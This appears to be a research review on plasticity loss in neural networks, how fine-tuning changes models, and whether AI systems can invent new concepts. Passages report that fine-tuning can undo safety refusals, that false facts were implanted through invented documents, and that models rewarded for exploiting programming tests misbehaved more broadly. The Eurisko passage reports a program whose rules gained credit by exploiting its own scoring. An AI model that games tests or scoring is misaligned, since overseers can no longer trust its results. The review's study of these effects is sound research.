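A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from rewards, and its behavior determines what data it collects next. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated its networks 100,000 times on them before normal training resumed. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

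That training setup is unrealistic, but a milder version of the problem also occurred with nine updates per step. The robot learned poorly. To check whether poor data was the cause, Nikishin and colleagues gave all its stored experience to a new network, which quickly learned to run well. The data were therefore good enough, and the first network had failed to learn from them.

As a remedy, they periodically gave some layers new random weights while keeping the stored experience. Across 26 Atari games, this raised the typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robots, it raised one algorithm's score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. For the Atari player, they reset only the last of five layers, so the features from the earlier layers must still have been useful. The same was true when researchers retrained the last layer on Waterbirds.

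### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied much longer training. They made a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. They trained a network on 1,200 pictures from one pair, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

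The best networks got 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they were close to or below the level of a linear classifier. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a decline from 89% to 77%. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because each test covers only what the network has just been trained on.

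In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added classes five at a time and kept all the old pictures in training. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100. Plasticity loss can also occur when the task never changes. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every attempt.

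### What goes wrong inside

Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms.

- Dead units. A common type of unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the sum becomes negative for every example, the output is always zero and so is the gradient. Training then no longer changes the unit's incoming weights.
- Growing weights. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. In networks that rescale their features at each layer, the relative change is what matters, so large weights slow learning.
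- Falling rank. Two units that always respond alike provide only one feature. The rank of a layer measures how many independent features it has. Dohare and colleagues count the directions needed to account for 99% of the variety in its outputs.
- Curvature. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that learning fails once the loss is almost flat in nearly all directions, because few changes to the weights then make a difference.

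These symptoms often appear together. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found that dead or duplicate units became more common as accuracy fell in four kinds of network. But no single symptom accounts for the loss of plasticity. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), a network's accuracy on the ImageNet pairs fell from 81.8% to 54.9%, and 90% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead by the end. With a lower learning rate, nearly half of the units in that layer died, but the network lost no plasticity. Limiting the size of the weights also prevented the loss, although 91% of the units in the first hidden layer were dead.

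*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that networks with many layers but only linear units do not lose plasticity. Nonlinear units therefore seem to be part of the cause, but a network without them can learn only linear rules.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss by replacing a few little-used units during training. Their method, continual backpropagation, repeats these steps:

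1. Make a prediction and update all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Update a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights.
3. Exclude units that are too new to judge, for example those less than 1,000 updates old.
4. Add a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter exceeds 1, select the unit with the lowest score and subtract 1.
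5. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. With a replacement fraction of 0.00001 per update, the method replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment with growing numbers of classes. The ant also kept improving when the researchers combined the method with a small penalty on large weights. Shrink and perturb, or a weight penalty alone, also worked well on the ImageNet pairs. Dohare and colleagues conclude that plasticity loss is not intrinsic to deep learning, since small changes to the training procedure can prevent it.

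### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of text each time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. All the models at some point began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, and the larger ones did so later. The results roughly fit

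T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters, leaving out the token embeddings. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Developers already train beyond such amounts: Llama-3-8B learned from 15 trillion tokens. But these figures extrapolate far beyond the largest model tested.

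The effect was also small. The largest model had improved by just over 1.5% on the measure of learning speed before its decline began. A model past its best point can still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after the first cycle. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had scored higher before fine-tuning. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They explain the decline by arguing that longer training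 makes a model more fragile. In small test models, random noise of the same size did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning may therefore have disrupted more of what the billion-parameter model had already learned, which is a different problem from being unable to learn.

Heavy fine-tuning can also make a model improve less from later training. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics problems for either 2 or 32 passes, then continued with reinforcement learning. The 32-pass model began reinforcement learning slightly ahead, solving 15.8% of test problems compared with 15.2%, but it gained less. It put almost all its probability on a single next token, and its weights moved less even though its gradients were larger. The model regained much of its ability to improve when the researchers moved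 its weights partway back to their values before fine-tuning and fully reset the units most responsible for the overconfidence.

Less extreme fine-tuning may do little harm. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, for 20 passes each, and found the later tasks only mildly harder to fit. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more adaptable when their original training used stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Some of these models performed worse than others before fine-tuning but outperformed them afterward.

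### What fine-tuning changes

A model can learn a new task easily and still keep most of its old computation. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers whose abilities they knew. One model could count how often the letter "a" occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, using strings in which b's always outnumbered a's by the same amount. A model could get these right by counting the a's and adding a constant.

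Fine-tuning usually added a small change, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, on top of the old ability. Removing a few weights or units, or training for a few steps on the original data, could bring the old behavior back. A linear probe could also recover the old answers from the fine-tuned model's features. The researchers found similar results in a language model trained on simple children's stories. They used the low learning rates typical of fine-tuning, so the results do not show what longer training or higher learning rates would do.

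This matters for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, reports evidence that developers' usual methods make mostly shallow changes to the model and that further fine-tuning can easily undo the refusals.

The number of weights that training changes is a poor guide to how deeply it changes the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% of the weights practically unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged. Yet the changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all layers, and within each table of weights they affected almost every independent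 direction. A sparse update can therefore alter the whole network, while small changes to many weights can amount to a wrapper around features the network already has.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured damage to the groups of attention components that carried out existing skills in a 3-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on science questions disrupted these groups more than reinforcement learning did, but it taught the model the new task faster. Fine-tuning can therefore alter existing computation, though this result doesn't show that it can replace an old skill with a better one.

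### How deeply models hold implanted facts

False facts offer another test of whether training has revised a model's knowledge. If it has, the model should also use the new fact to answer related questions and keep giving it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 such facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

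The model then used most of the facts in indirect tasks, such as writing software for an oven. It usually maintained them when a second model argued against them over four turns, and when it was told that its recent training had included something false. Putting a fact in the model's instructions instead of training on it also affected indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. A method that edits selected weights did poorly on most tests.

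Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements inside a smaller model. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before. The features of true and implanted statements can differ for reasons other than disbelief, such as the unusual style of the invented documents.

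Even a belief that passes these tests may not change how a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used invented documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in programming tests is acceptable. The model endorsed this view under questioning and in debate. But when later training rewarded such exploits, it still began to misbehave in unrelated situations, as models not trained on the documents did. Other documents did steer what the model learned. These linked the exploits to new ethical opinions, for which the model had no existing association to overcome. The tests in conversation could not distinguish the beliefs that affected later learning from those that did not.

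### When networks do replace an early solution

Networks sometimes replace memorized answers with a general rule long after they fit the training data. Power and colleagues named this grokking in 2022, after training small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results. The networks soon got every entry in that part right but did badly on the rest of the table. With far more training on the same entries, accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

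One common explanation for grokking is that weight decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero after the training error has vanished. If a general rule needs smaller weights than a long list of memorized answers, training will slowly favor the rule. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) notes that weight decay strength, model size and the amount of data all affect whether grokking happens, and that the rank of the features can fall when it does. A falling rank can therefore accompany either a better solution or a loss of plasticity.

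Grokking does not always happen. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with about 10 million parameters trained for 1.5 million steps on addition and subtraction and was about 98% accurate on familiar kinds of problem, but it got none of 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7 right. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a transition similar to grokking in a large language model, whose internal processing kept changing after its training loss had leveled off. Grokking shows that a network can reorganize its features without a reset, but the published cases mostly involve one fixed set of data, whereas the networks that lost plasticity had to keep learning from new data.

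Developers can also discard the old network and train a new one on all the data. This removes any error caused by the order of training, as Ash and Adams showed in experiments with fresh networks. Dohare and colleagues note that retraining a large language model this way may cost millions of dollars each time. *FIRE* (2026) found that language models whose weights were all reset and then trained only briefly did worse than models that continued training, because the loss of knowledge outweighed the gain in plasticity. Even full retraining cannot remove an error that the data and objective would produce again, such as the reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

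## Can a learning system replace its own framework?

Engineers who retrain a network from scratch usually keep the same encoding, architecture and objective. If one of these causes an error, a person has to notice and change it, as researchers did when they gave an orbit model ordinary numbers and a shorter context. Several writers argue that current AI systems cannot make such changes themselves and can only search within concepts people have given them.

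Neural networks learn their features from data, and in grokking they can replace an early solution with a more general one. Those who argue that a learning system cannot replace its own framework accept this. They say the limit lies in what functions training can reach, in inventing reusable concepts, or in judging which concepts to keep.

### Errors outside a fixed set of hypotheses

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose conjectures that go beyond their observations and then try to refute them. The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation describes unseen mechanisms and is hard to alter without spoiling it. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, builds on both to argue that today's language models cannot correct certain errors. With a fixed architecture A, set of tokens V and maximum context length L, a model can represent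 only the family

H(A, V, L) = {p_θ : θ is any setting of the parameters}

where p_θ gives the probability of each possible next token. Training changes θ but never adds a function to the family. An error is unreachable if no hypothesis in the family can express the correction. Engineers can enlarge the family, for example with a longer context or an external memory, but Thomas treats this as outside intervention unless the system can modify itself.

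The fact that the family is fixed doesn't mean that the ideas a model can express are fixed. A processor has a fixed set of instructions but can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was built. A language model can likewise write down a new definition and reason with it without changing its parameters. A standard language model also gives every token a probability above zero, so no text that fits in its context is impossible. But if a model gave each token of a 1,000-token argument a probability of one half, the whole argument would have a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰¹. The claim is therefore more plausible when it is about what a system can find with a realistic amount of search.

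Thomas also argues that passive observation cannot in general reveal causes. Suppose the records show two switches on a machine always in the same position. Switch A may move switch B, or B may move A. More records of the same kind would not settle this, but moving A by hand and watching B would. This limit is real, but it comes from a missing kind of data, so experiments can remove it without new hypotheses. It also applies less to AI agents that run experiments, and to models whose training text describes experiments that people have run.

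### Inventing concepts and judging them

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, state the limit in terms of search. Their "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing and keeping new basic concepts, or primitives, instead of recombining the existing ones. They consider a family of tasks and a system with a fixed search budget. A new primitive earns its place if it meets two conditions:

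- The length of its own description, plus the total length of the solutions that use it, is less than the total length of the solutions without it.
- At least one task that the system could not solve within its budget becomes solvable.

Suppose a system writes programs by chaining 10 basic operations and can try 10 million programs per task. It can find any six-step program, because there are only a million of them, but it will almost never find a particular twelve-step program among the trillion possible. Now suppose it stores a useful six-step program as an eleventh operation. A task that requires this sequence twice in a row now needs only a two-step program, and there are 121 of those.

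(As written, the second condition makes the first almost empty. Cao and Yang give an unsolved task an infinite length, so a single one makes the old total infinite. Comparing lengths only on tasks that were solvable both before and after would avoid this.)

The eleventh operation is made entirely of old ones, but it makes new tasks solvable. Recombining old operations can therefore also be inventing, as long as the system keeps the result and reuses it. A program called DreamCoder already does this. It solves tasks, adds fragments that recur in its solutions to a library of reusable functions, and uses the larger library on later tasks. Cao and Yang acknowledge this but point out that DreamCoder works in a formal language, on a given range of tasks, with a test of success that people supplied.

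Their evidence for a wider gap is thin. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has learned no mathematics, and ask whether it would form the concept of number. They answer that no current system does this, but describe no experiment.

Their second limit, the "verifier gap", is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes a test exists but is slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In harder cases, the problems that would show a concept's value cannot be stated until people have the concept. Before anyone had the idea of entropy, for example, physicists could not have scored it by how well it answered questions about entropy.

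A system that sets its own standard can also corrupt it. Eurisko, an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for choosing which ideas to pursue. According to Cao and Yang, some of its rules gained credit by exploiting the scoring.

People have no reliable method for closing the verifier gap either. Cao and Yang say that human science partly copes because many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions, and the community later finds out which ideas were useful. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that science still gets stuck in its frameworks. In 1894, for example, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift. Mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider, and the British accepted a circulation theory like his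 only later. A fair comparison would set an AI system against a research community over decades, because a single scientist would often fail the same test.

### From learned features to a new language

*The Next Fourier Transform* (Fanelli, 2026) distinguishes what deep networks already do from what they may not be able to do. Representation learning produces an encoding that improves performance on a task. Representation invention produces a new system of variables or relations that people can use outside the machine. A representational revolution changes how a group of problems relate to one another, so that methods for one begin to work for others.

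Fanelli's main example is Fourier analysis, which describes a shape as a sum of waves. Take a metal rod of length π with both ends held at temperature zero. If its starting temperature is a sum of waves sin(nx) with amounts bₙ, then in suitable units each amount changes independently:

bₙ(t) = bₙ(0) e^(−n²t)

For a plucked string of the same length, the amounts follow bₙ(0) cos(nt). The same waves turn both the heat problem and the vibration problem into a list of simple ones. Daniel Bernoulli had described a vibrating string with these waves before Joseph Fourier, but mathematicians could use them more widely after Fourier's work.

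Fanelli describes such changes by assigning a cost c(P → Q) to carrying a way of thinking from problem P to problem Q. A revolution makes large, lasting changes to many of these costs. The costs have no natural unit, and someone has to choose the thresholds and the group of problems, so the method helps organize a judgment but is not a measurement.

A network may learn an excellent feature because that feature lowers its loss, so the claim about fixed representations must concern more than learned features. To replace its framework, a system would also have to recognize that its current concepts are causing failures on several problems, find better concepts without being told which ones, and use them beyond the first case.

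### A model that has never heard of relativity

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, has proposed testing this ability by asking whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Willison quotes this proposal from the report on the language model Talkie. In Einstein's theory, gravity is the curvature of space and time rather than a force between bodies, as Newton had described it.

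Researchers have begun building models that learn only from old text. The table compares three of them with a modern model on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The scores come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM. *Introducing talkie* by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describes Talkie.

| Model | Newest intended text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
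|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The old-text models are too weak for Hassabis's test. They do little better than guessing on the questions. The questions use modern language and some modern knowledge, which puts the models at a disadvantage, but a model with scores this low could fail to find general relativity for many ordinary reasons. Larger models would need more text, and old text is scarce because nobody can write more of it. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion tokens, and Luo and colleagues already trained on it about two and a half times over.

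A success would be hard to trust, because later knowledge gets into these models in several ways. Talkie correctly identified who was US president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* starts from a restricted base model because the standard GPT-1900 includes some later data. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalog notes. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce later knowledge, because the example answers usually come from present-day people or models.

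Luo and colleagues addressed this last risk by accepting an example answer only if its words came from a historical passage or a short list of function words. But a modern model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and modern models helped choose which examples to keep.

They also measured the probability their model assigned to short descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The old-text models assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. This is good evidence that the cutoff works on average, but Hassabis's test needs a stricter guarantee, because a single 30-token sentence explaining that gravity is curvature could give the answer away, even though it would make up less than a billionth of TypewriterLM's training text.

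Telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *ExAnte* (2025) tested several wordings of this instruction. On a task about scientific publications, at least 38% of answers relied on later knowledge with every wording. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but nobody can easily check whether an answer uses later knowledge.

A prompt can also give away too much of the answer. Asking for a theory in which gravity bends space supplies the central idea, but a vaguer question may not lead anywhere. Panchekha doubts that scientists of the time could have written a comprehensible prompt that would have led a language model to discoveries such as calculus or special relativity.

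Even if a model trained only on text up to 1911 produced Einstein's general theory of relativity, that would not show that it can invent mathematics. The theory uses a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann introduced in a lecture of 1854, published in 1868, so the training text could have included it. Fanelli would count such a result as recovering or redeploying a known representation. But Einstein did not invent that geometry either, so if his applying it to gravity counts as replacing a framework, a machine's doing the same should count too.

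Fanelli proposes a stronger test with new problems. Researchers would choose several tasks that become much easier once someone abandons the obvious way of describing them, and would not tell the system that it needs a new description. Because the problems are new, the answers would not be in the training data, but the researchers must still know at least one better description of each task to be sure that it qualifies.

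### Noticing that a theory no longer fits

Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, study a smaller part of the problem, which is how a system could tell that a theory needs new concepts and not just an adjustment. One of their cases is the addition of speeds. In everyday life, speeds u and v add up to u + v. Near the speed of light c, the right formula is

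(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

In special relativity, two speeds of 0.6c combine to about 0.88c instead of 1.2c. The researchers call this change an extension because it adds a speed that nothing can exceed. They use "deformation" for a correction that keeps the old concepts, such as the one for a pendulum swinging at large angles.

Their test has 30 cases from six areas of physics, half of each type. For every case, a program receives data from the old conditions, the new conditions and the range between, along with three to five candidate theories. It fits each candidate to the old and new data separately and gives it a penalty that combines

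- errors on the three sets of data
- disagreement between the two fitted versions in the middle range
- violations of known constraints
- failure to reproduce the old theory where it worked
- a charge for adding concepts.

The candidate with the lowest total penalty was the intended theory in 27 of the 30 cases and the right type of theory in all 30. Choosing only by fit to the new data gave both the intended theory and the right type in 27 cases. Most of the success therefore came from ordinary curve fitting, and the extra penalty terms corrected the type in three cases.

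Olivieri and Hernández supplied every candidate and decided in advance which ones counted as extensions, so the program did not have to invent anything. They leave generating candidates to future work. Whether a candidate counts as an extension also depends heavily on the language used to describe it. For example, the new formula for speeds uses only multiplication, addition and division, so a program that searches through algebraic formulas could reach it without changing its language.

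### The network and the system around it

A trained network with fixed weights can introduce a concept in its working text, but the concept disappears with that text. If the system can save files, it can store the definition and reload it for another problem. A search procedure lets it try many definitions, and a checker lets it reject those that fail. A system with all these parts can build up a vocabulary of concepts even if its weights never change.

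Programs that propose candidates and reject those that fail matter for Thomas's argument because their method is close to Popper's account of how knowledge grows. Cao and Yang place such programs, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on the second level of a four-level scale. Systems on the first level answer directly, and those on the second improve their answers using a fixed checker. Systems on the third can also add concepts within limits that people set, as DreamCoder does. Systems on the fourth would also revise their own standards, but Cao and Yang think no system has reached that level. The Red Queen Darwin Gödel machine, which they mention, is a partial exception because it changes its own code and its evaluator together as it searches.

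Filling a library with useless concepts makes every later search longer. Cao and Yang suggest removing a concept if its absence does no harm, and training the useful ones into the network. The second step would be difficult because a trained network's features are hard to change.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI systems can do more than rearrange what they have learned. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes two results that needed little human guidance. In February, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration to solve a combinatorics problem he had worked on for several weeks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It built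 counterexamples with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

These cases weaken another of Thomas's arguments, that language models only appear to create knowledge because the people talking to them ask the right questions, criticize the answers and keep the good ones. The people involved gave so little guidance that they are unlikely to have supplied the decisive idea. They did choose the problems, and failed attempts attract less attention than successes. This selection can make such systems seem to succeed more often than they do, but it doesn't affect whether a particular proof contains a new idea.

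The Erdős result applies existing tools to a new area. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may go further. The conjecture was long a central open problem in theoretical computer science. It implies that, under the usual assumptions, even slightly improving on the standard approximations for many optimization problems is computationally impractical. OpenAI released the AI's proof in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof's construction as completely new.

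In July, before this proof, Cao and Yang had written that AI's new theorems came overwhelmingly from searching with fixed primitives. But a fixed formal language still allows new concepts. Lean has a small set of basic rules, but anyone can define new objects in it, and mathematicians have used it to define a large part of their subject. Similarly, a Galois group is a collection of rearrangements of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians already knew about solutions and rearrangements, but the group gave them a new object to study and a way to compare equations that look unrelated. An idea can therefore often be both new and a recombination of existing ones.

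How often people reuse an idea is a better guide to whether it is a new concept. Researchers could measure part of this with the Lean proof by replacing each new definition with what it stands for and seeing how much longer the proof becomes. That alone would show only that the definition is convenient in one proof. They could then give the new construction to other mathematicians and AI systems and check whether it reduces the work needed to solve related problems. For a fair comparison, the problems must not be chosen because the construction was known to help with them.

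Output that seems novel is not enough to show that a system has replaced its own framework. Lenat's Automated Mathematician seemed to discover mathematical concepts by changing small programs. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. A modern model may likewise owe some of its apparent inventiveness to concepts in its training text, which are harder to trace.

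Moshkovitz's judgment is good evidence that the AI produced something new to the field. It is too early to tell whether the construction from the Unique Games proof will change how mathematicians approach other problems. As of December 2026, they have had only two months to reuse it, whereas Fourier's methods took decades to spread.

These results do little to close the verifier gap, because people had stated the conjectures and proofs can be checked. A checker can establish that a proof with a new definition is correct, but not whether the definition is worth studying. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

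A gap of this kind could come from the training objective and the available feedback rather than a lack of concepts for open-ended work. Developers can train a model on millions of checked answers in mathematics or programming, but they have no equally easy and reliable way to score a research direction. To test this explanation, researchers could train similar models on open-ended tasks with expert feedback of varying quality, then measure performance on tasks from fields absent from that training. If better feedback closed much of the gap in those fields, a lack of concepts would be a less likely cause.
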